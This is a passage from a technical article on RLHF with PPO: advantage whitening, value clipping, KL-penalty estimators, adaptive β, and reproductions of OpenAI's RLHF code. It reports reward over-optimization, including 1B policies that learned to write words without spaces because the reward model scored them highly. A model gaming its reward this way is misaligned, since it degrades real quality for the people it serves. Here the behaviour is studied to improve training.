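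Copying the function between software libraries can change the result too. TensorFlow computes the variance by dividing by the number of values $n$, while PyTorch divides by $n-1$ by default. In the blog post's example of nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0, the smallest becomes 0.05 in TensorFlow and 0.14 in PyTorch. The difference is negligible with thousands of tokens in a batch.

### Advantage whitening

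Advantage whitening replaces each advantage with

$$\tilde{A}_t = \frac{A_t - \mu_A}{\sigma_A + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation over a batch, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Without it, the strength of the policy update depends on the scale of the rewards. Very large advantages can make an update too aggressive, and very small ones can make it vanish, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. Whitening lets one learning rate work for reward models with different ranges. It was also one of the three changes that made PPO improve the coding model in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

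The result depends on which advantages the program whitens together. Take a batch of four, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.45, and compare whitening the whole batch with whitening two minibatches of two:

| Raw advantage | Whole batch | Minibatches (0.9, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.3) | Minibatches (0.9, −0.3) and (0.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.34 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −1 | 1 |
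| 0.1 | −0.45 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.3 | −1.34 | −1 | −1 |

In the first split, PPO would discourage the action with an advantage of 0.5 and encourage the one with 0.1, and a different shuffle would reverse this. The example is extreme because normalizing any two unequal numbers gives 1 and −1, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives noise in minibatch statistics as one reason PPO often trains more stably with large batches. A minibatch of language-model data may hold thousands of tokens, but tokens from the same response tend to have similar advantages, so it contains less independent information than the same number of unrelated tokens would.

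*Magistral* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, whitened advantages within minibatches and found that performance got worse when a batch of 8,192 responses was split into more than two minibatches. This could be because smaller minibatches have noisier statistics, or because using more minibatches means more updates on responses from an outdated policy.

Padding can also distort the statistics. Lambert's sample code takes the mean and standard deviation over every position in the array, including the dummy tokens after short responses. The return at those positions is zero, so the computed advantage is the negative of the value function's prediction. Adding four padding positions with a prediction of 0.5 to the batch above lowers the mean from 0.3 to −0.1, and a raw advantage of 0.1 then normalizes to 0.39 instead of −0.45. The code leaves padding out of the final loss, but only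 after it has changed the sign of a real token's advantage.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, argue that subtracting the mean can turn a small positive advantage negative, which hampers exploration. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, proves, however, that batch-level whitening leaves the optimum of an update unchanged, because it applies the same mean and standard deviation to every sample. GRPO lacks this guarantee because it divides by a separate standard deviation for each prompt's group of responses.

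The two claims are compatible. Lowering all advantages by the same amount has no effect on average, since the probabilities of the possible next tokens must add up to 1 and can't all fall together. In a finite batch, however, it can change the update, because the batch contains only the sampled tokens and because the sign of an advantage decides which of PPO's clipping limits applies. If the value function is accurate, advantages average about zero and there is little to subtract. A mean of 0.3 suggests that the value function's predictions were too low. Subtracting 0.3 is a sensible correction if the error is spread evenly across prompts, but a poor one if it comes from a few of them.

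Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem when nearly all rewards are equal. The advantages 0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01 have a standard deviation of 0.007, so they become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same values that 1, 0, 0 and −1 would become. A difference that may be only estimation noise then has the same influence as one a hundred times larger. If all four advantages are equal, they become zero and the batch has no effect on the policy.

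This can happen in training on math problems, where the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If 99 of 100 responses are correct and the baseline is their average reward, the wrong one has an advantage of −0.99 before whitening and −9.95 afterwards. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning models, tested the division by the standard deviation on Qwen3 models with 1,024 responses per batch and no value function. On easy problems, the rewards soon became nearly uniform, and removing the division made training more stable and more effective. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied and removing it made little difference. The study's text describes subtracting a mean over the batch, but its formula averages over the responses to a single prompt, so it is unclear which mean the code used.

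Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a value function. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve, which a sound program should learn almost perfectly. Training reward was comparable with and without advantage whitening, but the model trained without it did better on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems outside the training data. The whitened advantages grew in magnitude as the policy approached the optimum, while the raw ones stayed small. On a set of about 40,300 problems, which the model was still far from mastering, removing whitening brought only modest gains. *Magistral* compared minibatch whitening, whitening within each prompt's group and no whitening, and found no significant difference in test performance or in how response length grew.

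These experiments suggest that whitening does the most harm late in training, on problems the model almost always solves. All three used tasks with checkable answers, and the harm may be smaller in RLHF because a reward model trained on human preferences gives graded scores, which are less likely to become identical. But graded scores can still be very close together. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that dividing by a group's standard deviation gives rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 much the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1.

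### Value clipping

Value clipping replaces the value function's usual squared error, $(V - R)^2$ for a prediction $V$ and a target $R$, with

$$L_V = \max\Big[(V - R)^2,\; \big(\mathrm{clip}(V,\, V_{\mathrm{old}} - \varepsilon_v,\, V_{\mathrm{old}} + \varepsilon_v) - R\big)^2\Big]$$

where $V_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the prediction from before the current round of updates. The aim is to keep one noisy batch from moving the predictions too far, since errors in them also distort the advantages. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a stabilization detail that many implementations omit.

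Let the old prediction be 0, the limit $\varepsilon_v$ 0.2 and the target 1:

| Prediction $V$ | $(V-R)^2$ | Clipped term | Gradient of the loss | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.69 | 1.44 | −2.6 | rises |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −1.8 | rises |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0 | none |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 2.0 | falls |

Once the prediction passes 0.2, the clipped term is the larger of the two. It equals 0.64 whatever the prediction, so the gradient is zero even though the prediction is still 0.8 short of the target. The gradient stays at zero until the prediction reaches 1.8, so a prediction that overshoots to 1.5 isn't corrected in that round either. As with PPO's clipping of probability ratios, a single large step can still jump past the limit.

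Reward scale changes the effect of value clipping but not of ratio clipping. A limit of 0.2 on a probability ratio always means a change of 20%, but a limit of 0.2 on a value is in the same units as the reward. If all rewards are ten times larger, the target is 10 and the limit allows the prediction to move 2% of the distance per round. If they are ten times smaller, the target is 0.1 and the prediction can reach it without hitting the limit. Engstrom and colleagues noted that OpenAI's robot-control code nevertheless used the same number for both limits.

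Qi and colleagues restrict the value function in another way, by limiting where its predictions can lie rather than how far they can move. When rewards run from 0 to 1, no expected reward can fall outside that range, yet the usual linear output layer did predict such values. They pass its output $z$ through an arctangent:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right)$$

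For rewards from 0 to 1, an output of 0 becomes 0.5 and an output of 10 becomes 0.97. In the small test, this bound made unstable training stable. On the larger problem set, removing it slowed learning and lowered the AIME score. The method needs a known reward range, which a typical RLHF reward model doesn't have. Even with a known range, KL penalties inside the reward could push returns beyond it.

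### How the operations interact

In OpenAI's RLHF code, the value function's output layer starts with all weights at zero, so its first predictions are all 0. The scores start with a standard deviation of about 1, so a value-clipping limit of 0.2 per round would equal a fifth of a typical score. Whitening the token rewards would make this limit much stricter, even if the programmer didn't intend it. Only the last token of a response carries the score, so for 24-token responses, if the scores average zero and the KL penalties are small, the standard deviation over all tokens is about $1/\sqrt{24} = 0.2$. Dividing by it makes a typical score 4.9 instead of 1, and the same limit is then only 4% of a typical score. For 400-token responses, a typical score would be 20 and the limit would be 1% of it.

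Advantage whitening can hide the effect of reward scaling. If a program doubles all rewards after the KL penalty and the value function's predictions double too, the advantages double, and whitening removes the doubling. An experiment that switches reward scaling on and off while whitening advantages therefore mostly measures the effect on the value function. That effect can be large. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalizing the value function's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but harmful on Walker2d, and suspected that it changed how quickly the value function learned. But scaling the scores before the KL penalty changes what the policy is optimizing, and whitening can't undo that.

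Whitening the advantages also does not remove the length incentive that whitening the rewards creates. If a 10-token response has lost 0.1 and a 100-token response has lost 1.0, subtracting the same mean from both leaves the 0.9 gap unchanged.

In OpenAI's robot-control code, reward scaling may matter mainly because value clipping is on. If the two interact this way, testing one operation at a time can give opposite answers depending on the starting program. Suppose the value function starts at 0 and has five rounds to reach its target, which it would easily reach without clipping, but value clipping strictly limits its change to 0.2 per round. The table shows the share of the target it reaches.

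| | Rewards unscaled (target 10) | Rewards divided by 10 (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Value clipping on | 10% | 100% |
| Value clipping off | 100% | 100% |

Reward scaling and value clipping interact, so testing them one at a time gives different conclusions depending on the starting point. A researcher who starts with both and removes each separately would conclude that reward scaling is essential and value clipping is harmless. Starting with neither and adding each separately would suggest that reward scaling is useless and value clipping is harmful. All four observations are correct, but seeing the interaction requires the full table of four combinations.

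Advantage whitening interacts similarly with the learning rate. *Muesli* (2021), which describes a reinforcement-learning algorithm tested on Atari games, notes that normalized advantages don't become small near the optimum, so the algorithm relies on a decaying learning rate to converge. Removing the decay could therefore do more damage with whitening than without it. Even with raw advantages, the updates may not fade out, because optimizers such as Adam divide each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which partly offsets the shrinking gradients.

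The same difficulty limits what we can conclude from Qi and colleagues' largest experiment, which trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. The baseline used an unbounded value function and whitened advantages, and its AIME accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 steps. Bounding the values and removing the whitening together gave substantially higher accuracy. Qi and colleagues tested the two changes separately only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and on the larger problem set the value function in those tests was also given the correct answers. The large-model result is good evidence for making both changes, but either one alone might have been enough.

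## How does the handling of the KL penalty change the result?

A KL penalty toward a reference model was still the most popular restraint on the policy in RLHF as of 2026, according to Lambert. But a paper that says only "we use a KL penalty" leaves several choices open:

- The program can subtract the penalty from the reward, as PPO traditionally does, or add it to the loss, as GRPO does.
- The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, so the program has to estimate it from samples, and several formulas exist.
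- The coefficient β can stay fixed or adapt during the run.
- The reference model can stay frozen, jump to the current policy from time to time, or follow it slowly as a moving average.

Some recent programs drop the penalty altogether.

### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, defined the three estimators that programs commonly use. For a response or token $y$ sampled from the policy, let $\ell = \log\pi_\theta(y) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. Then

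$$k_1 = \ell, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell$$

The average of $k_1$ is exactly the KL divergence, but individual values are very noisy and often negative. $k_2$ is never negative, but its average differs somewhat from the KL divergence. $k_3$ adds the term $e^{-\ell} - 1$ to $k_1$. This term averages zero because $e^{-\ell}$ is the ratio $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which averages 1 under the policy. Adding the term cancels much of the noise in $k_1$ and keeps $k_3$ from going negative.

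Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions a tenth of a standard deviation apart. The standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true KL divergence, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. When the distributions were a full standard deviation apart, $k_2$ had a bias of 25% of the true KL divergence, while $k_3$ had no bias and a slightly lower standard deviation, so Schulman concluded that $k_3$ appeared to be strictly better.

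That advantage disappears when the policy is much narrower than the reference model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, sampled from a normal distribution a fifth as wide as the reference. In four trials of 10,000 samples each, the standard deviation of $k_3$ ranged from 1.5 to 26.7, while that of $k_1$ stayed near 0.7.

### What each estimator does as a loss

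Training uses the gradient of the KL penalty rather than its value, and a good estimate of the value can have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy affects an estimator's average by changing both its value for each response and how often the policy produces that response. When a program differentiates the estimator as a loss, the samples are already fixed, so the gradient includes only the change in value.

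The intended gradient is

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

and differentiating the estimators gives

$$\nabla k_1 = \nabla\log\pi_\theta, \qquad \nabla k_2 = \ell\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta, \qquad \nabla k_3 = (1 - e^{-\ell})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$$

On fresh samples, $\nabla k_1$ averages zero, because $\sum_y \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta = \nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta$ and the probabilities add up to 1. As a loss, $k_1$ therefore adds noise and does not, on average, pull the policy toward the reference model. $\nabla k_2$ averages exactly the intended gradient. In $\nabla k_3$, the $k_1$ part also averages zero, which leaves $-\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. This is the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the divergence with the two models swapped. Most papers call the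 intended divergence the reverse KL and the swapped one the forward KL, but *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for the swapped one.

Suppose a policy chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The policy has one parameter, the logit of A, so $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B.

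| | Sample is A | Sample is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $k_1$ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| Value of $k_2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| Value of $k_3$ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |
| Gradient of $k_1$ | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 |
| Gradient of $k_2$ | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| Gradient of $k_3$ | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 |

The true divergence is 0.193 and its true gradient is 0.222. Only $k_2$ gets the gradient right, and only $k_2$ gets the value wrong.

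Tang and Munos point out that all of the restraint from $k_3$ comes from the term that Schulman added to reduce noise. This restraint is weaker than that of $k_2$ when the sample is A and much stronger when the sample is B. If a token has a probability of 0.001 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference model, $k_3$ multiplies its gradient by −99 and $k_2$ by −4.6, but the policy samples that token only once in a thousand tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, warns that with $k_3$ in the loss the penalty "barely regularizes". That describes batches without such rare tokens better than it describes the average restraint, which in the example is stronger than intended.

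The two divergences also have different optima. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, the worse answer has a probability of about 0.005% with the intended penalty and 4.8% with the forward KL. In simulations with 100 possible actions, Tang and Munos confirmed that training with $k_3$ as the loss converges to the forward-KL optimum.

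### In the reward or in the loss

When the penalty is part of the reward, the program treats the KL estimate as a fixed number and multiplies it by $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. For $k_1$ this gives $\ell\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the intended gradient. PPO's traditional use of $k_1$ in the reward is therefore correct, although $k_1$ would be useless as a loss.

With $k_3$ in the reward, the average in the two-action case is 0.8 × 0.095 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.584 × 0.8 = −0.078. The sign is wrong, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model. This happens because $k_3$ penalizes both actions but penalizes B more, and the policy already chooses B too rarely, so training makes B even rarer.

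Using $k_3$ in both places gives 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222, which is correct. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the company that introduced GRPO, gets the same effect by multiplying $k_3$ in the loss by the ratio between the current and the sampling policy. This ratio equals 1 on fresh samples, but its gradient supplies the missing −0.078. The ratio also corrects for samples from an outdated policy, which bias even the gradient of $k_2$, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes.

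A small change to the estimator can also cause problems when the KL penalty is in the reward. The AlpacaFarm code replaces negative values of $k_1$ with zero to reduce noise, according to *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023). In the two-action case, this would double the average estimate to 0.376 but cut the gradient to 0.075, a third of the intended one, because the policy would no longer get a bonus for choosing B, which it chooses less often than the reference model does. Anyone reading the logged KL penalty would then overestimate how strongly it restrains the policy.

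Where the KL penalty is placed also determines which tokens are penalized for a divergence. Suppose the policy and the reference model agree on the probabilities of two possible first tokens, but after one of them the policy diverges by a total log-ratio of 2. With β = 0.1 and the penalty in the reward, that first token leads to a return 0.2 lower, so PPO trains the policy to avoid it. With the penalty in the loss, each token is penalized only for its own log-ratio, so neither first token is penalized. Liu and colleagues prove that $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss have the same gradient, but their proof treats the whole response as one action. When $k_2$ in the loss is applied token by token, it leaves out each token's effect on later ones.

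When PPO's clipping removes a token's gradient, it also removes the effect of a KL penalty in the reward, while a penalty in the loss still applies. GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation but does not rescale the penalty in the loss, so the effective β varies from prompt to prompt.

### What the experiments found

Tang and Munos found almost no difference between the correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss when the policy stayed close to the reference model. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with β = 0.001, both methods reached similar rewards at the same KL divergence, probably because the forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when two models are close. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the two models far apart at the start. The correct token-level gradient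 steadily reduced the divergence, while $k_3$ made little progress. Gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced the divergence even faster.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested $k_1$ and $k_3$, each in the reward and in the loss, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both models on MATH, with fresh samples for every update and β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β, as one would expect from a penalty with the wrong sign. With $k_1$ in the loss, some runs became unstable, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the added noise.

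The two remaining combinations, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss, both trained stably. At β = 0.05, $k_1$ in the reward scored higher by these relative margins:

| Model | Math tests | College science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

*What Broke & Why* recommends putting $k_1$ in the reward, partly because of a large advantage outside the training domain. In this experiment, that advantage was large only for Qwen.

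Liu and colleagues got a seemingly contrary result with GRPO and a much higher β of 0.5. They tested the estimators as losses on two Qwen2.5-Math models, again with fresh samples. The scores are averages over math benchmarks:

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| No KL penalty | 31.3 | 41.4 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 30.9 | 41.8 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 24.0 | 29.6 |
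| $k_3$ in the loss | 24.1 | 31.4 |

As the derivation predicts, using $k_1$ in the loss gave about the same result as using no penalty. But $k_2$, which has the intended gradient, scored no better than $k_3$. It also kept the policy closer to the reference model, and at this β staying closer evidently lowered accuracy a lot.

The same mechanism could explain why $k_1$ in the reward scored higher than $k_3$ in the loss in Shah and colleagues' experiment. Lower values of β gave higher scores with both stable combinations, so the one that restrained the policy less at a given β would have had an advantage. The policy did stay closer to the reference model with $k_3$ in the loss, as measured by the forward KL, but this isn't conclusive because the forward KL is the quantity that $k_3$ in the loss reduces.

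Another test by Shah and colleagues also supports the correct gradient. At β = 0.1, putting $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss beat putting it in the loss alone. But in the two-action case, the same correction also weakens the pull from 0.300 to 0.222. One would have to compare the scores at equal reverse KL to tell whether the gain came from a better gradient or a weaker penalty.

There is better evidence that the choice of estimator affects training stability. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested all three estimators as penalties on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. Training was unstable with $k_1$ and $k_3$ but smooth with $k_2$. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles, using responses from older versions of the policy. Runs without a penalty became unstable,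 and both $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss prevented this at a β of only 0.005.

### Reward over-optimization

If the policy moves too far from the reference model, its reward-model score can keep rising while the true quality of its responses falls. This is called reward over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a "gold" reward model stand in for people. The gold model labeled the comparisons, a second reward model (the proxy) learned from those labels, and the policy trained against the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

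$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the policy before training, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, the gold score is 1.00 at a KL divergence of 1, peaks at 1.36 at a divergence of 7.4, falls back to 0.98 at 25, and reaches zero at about 55.

In their experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. The penalty thus acted much like early stopping, by determining how much KL divergence a run reached.

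DPO over-optimizes too, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to those in the dataset. The same formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

A lower β does not always cause over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) varied β in online DPO, which applies DPO's loss to fresh responses from the policy. As β fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 Elo points. The penalty at β = 0.1 was preventing useful learning. The smoothed KL divergence at the two peaks was only 0.061 and 0.887, respectively, so the gold rating was probably still rising with KL divergence in these runs.

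A penalty on distance also discourages good changes along with bad ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tried several values of β with a GRPO variant on Pythia 1B, a small model trained to summarize posts. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference model but restricted exploration. A method that suppressed only the updates where the reward model seemed unreliable reached a higher gold score than any of the β values tried.

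The risk is smaller when a rule checks each answer, because the policy has no learned reward model to exploit. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) traces how GRPO papers with checkable answers lowered β from 0.04 to 0.001 and then often to zero. *AGPO* (2026) compared β values of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got 77.2%, 76.8% and 76.3% on MATH. The run without a penalty scored highest, but performance without one declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps.

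### Adaptive β and moving reference models

An adaptive β makes the KL divergence itself the setting that a researcher chooses. The program raises β when the measured divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below. A simple rule is

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left(1 + \eta\,\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}} - D_{\mathrm{target}}}{D_{\mathrm{target}}}\right)$$

With a target of 6, a measured divergence of 9 and $\eta = 0.1$, the controller raises β from 0.1 to 0.105. If a programmer doubles all the scores, the controller eventually doubles β to compensate. With a fixed β, the policy would drift further.

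*ClaHF* (2026), which applies RLHF to text classification, prints a rule of this kind with unbalanced parentheses. Read literally, the formula multiplies β by $1 + \eta$ even when the divergence is exactly on target, so β would keep growing. The code presumably does something else, but the formula doesn't show what.

Changing the reference model has a similar effect to lowering β. Suppose training reaches its optimum, then restarts with the same β and the resulting policy as the new reference. The second optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(2r/\beta)$, the same as if β had been halved with the original reference. After $i$ rounds, the effective coefficient is $\beta/i$.

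*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared occasional resets of the reference model with a schedule that used $\beta/i$ and kept the original reference model. The schedule beat a fixed $\beta$, but the resets reached higher gold rewards than the schedule. The paper attributes this to each reset anchoring the policy in a region where the reward model has already proved accurate. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and Xu and colleagues' improved PPO instead update the reference model gradually, using a moving average. With either approach, the policy can be far from the SFT model even when its KL divergence from the latest reference model is small.

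### Equal β or equal KL?

Two methods with the same β can end up at different distances from the reference model. On the example curve above, a method that stops at a KL divergence of 7.4 scores 1.36 and one that stops at 25 scores 0.98. The first method looks better, but because both lie on the same curve, the second could have matched it with a higher β or fewer steps. A fairer comparison runs each method with several values of β and plots quality against KL divergence. If one method's curve is higher throughout, its advantage doesn't come from a lucky choice of β. The KL measurements need to use the same estimator and the same reference model. They also need to treat length the same way, because a sum over tokens grows with the length of the response and an average doesn't.

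Equal KL isn't a perfect basis for comparison either. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve and to over-optimize, yet the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods. Some of the divergence in reinforcement learning apparently comes from changes that don't affect either reward model's score. A comparison at equal KL would penalize reinforcement learning for those changes, while a comparison at equal proxy score would not.

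DPO's β is especially hard to match to PPO's. Reward scaling can change PPO's effective β, but even with rewards on the same scale, the two coefficients affect training differently. PPO applies its KL penalty throughout training, measuring it on responses from the current policy. DPO's β only scales the log-ratios of responses in the dataset. DPO never computes a KL divergence, and its loss doesn't directly limit how the probabilities of other responses change.

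Suppose people prefer one response to another 73% of the time and the data reflect this. With β = 0.1, DPO's loss is lowest when the gap between the two log-ratios is 10. If the pair has only one label, the preference rate in the data is 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β. The learning rate and the number of passes over the data then largely determine how far the policy moves. PPO with the same β and bounded scores has an optimum at a finite distance from the reference policy.

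## Which unreported details were needed to reproduce RLHF with PPO?

Anyone who reproduces a published RLHF result has to settle all of these choices, from the scale of the scores to the form of the KL penalty, and some of them are usually specified in the code rather than the paper. Huang, Liu and von Werra reimplemented OpenAI's 2019 RLHF program and recorded the details they had to work out in the ICLR blog post *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) did the same for OpenAI's 2020 results on summarizing Reddit posts.

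### Rebuilding the 2019 program

In the simpler tasks from 2019, a model had to continue a text in a positive or descriptive style. Huang, Liu and von Werra first got the original program running so they could compare their PyTorch program with it. The original needed an old version of TensorFlow and one particular type of cloud machine. Some of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted, so they substituted similar datasets. On these tasks, their program produced nearly the same learning curves as the original.

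Summarization, the harder task, went badly. A training run took almost four days at $31 an hour, or about $3,000. The reward rose, but the policy overfitted, and it was difficult to get the behavior OpenAI had reported, in which the model copied well-chosen sentences from the source. The hourly price was for a machine that only OpenAI's original code required, so that code may have failed here too, perhaps because of the substituted data.

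### Where Adam adds its epsilon

The most surprising detail was in the optimizer. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. Both start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides them by $1-b_1^t$ and $1-b_2^t$, where $t$ is the step number and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are decay rates. With $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ for the corrected averages and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, PyTorch and TensorFlow subtract these amounts from a weight:

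$$\text{PyTorch: } \frac{\alpha\,\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{TensorFlow: } \frac{\alpha\,\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon/\sqrt{1-b_2^t}}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. TensorFlow adds it before the correction rather than after, which makes its effective value larger early in training. With the usual $b_2$ of 0.999, that value is 32 times the setting at step 1 and 1.3 times at step 1,000.

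Suppose $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$ and a weight's gradient is also $10^{-5}$ at every step. The table gives the size of the update as a share of the learning rate:

| Step | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 100 | 50% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 44% |

A weight with a gradient of 0.01 would move by at least 97% of the learning rate in either library. The placement therefore matters only for small gradients, which are common in large models. If a model has a billion weights and its overall gradient norm is 1, the typical gradient of a single weight is about $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

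Huang, Liu and von Werra recorded prompts, responses and rewards from the original program and fed them to their own, first with PyTorch's Adam and then with a version that copied TensorFlow's formula. After two passes, the policies had moved by these amounts:

| | Original program | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
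| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |

This is strong evidence for the cause, because the data were identical and copying one formula removed nearly all of the difference. In full training runs, the two optimizers performed about equally with GPT-2, but with the larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's Adam produced spikes in the KL divergence, as high as 17.5 in one run, compared with the adaptive KL penalty's target of 6.

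For weights with small gradients, TensorFlow's formula acts like learning-rate warmup, a schedule that starts with small steps and gradually enlarges them. Ordinary warmup would also have shrunk PyTorch's first steps, but equally for all weights. Neither reproduction tested warmup as a substitute for TensorFlow's formula. The 2019 program decayed the learning rate to zero during both reward-model and policy training. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues used cosine decay for supervised fine-tuning and the reward model and linear decay for PPO, and their settings list no warmup.

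### Reproducing the summarization results

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds for each size. They used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for all stages of training and all sizes, whereas OpenAI had searched for a separate rate for each stage. They then used GPT-3.5 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

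| Model size | Reward model's accuracy on human comparisons | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | just under 40% | below 20% in two runs |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% | higher than OpenAI's 1.3B model |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% | nearly 80% for the best run |

As in OpenAI's results, larger models did better at every stage. Individual scores didn't match, because the pretrained models and their sizes were different. The 2.8B and 6.9B models beat OpenAI's released 1.3B model, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the PPO code because both are much larger.

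The two failed 1B runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. With a β of 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, but these runs still achieved a higher total reward than the others. They had learned to write words with no spaces between them, which the reward model evidently scored very highly. The 1B reward model also agreed with GPT-3.5 less than half the time. A policy that optimized it perfectly might therefore still have lost to the human summaries, so one can't blame these failures on the PPO program alone.

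The win rates are harder to interpret because PPO's summaries were longer than the SFT model's, and GPT-3.5 tended to favor longer summaries. PPO still beat the SFT model among summaries of similar length. When Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues turned on reward whitening, the summaries became shorter and won less often, but the difference in win rate mostly disappeared at equal length. This is consistent with the length incentive that subtracting a mean from every token's reward can create.

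They list more than 20 details, but reward whitening is the only part of the PPO stage that they report switching on and off. For most of the others, the evidence is that a program with all of them worked, which doesn't show that each was necessary.

### Dropout and sampling temperature

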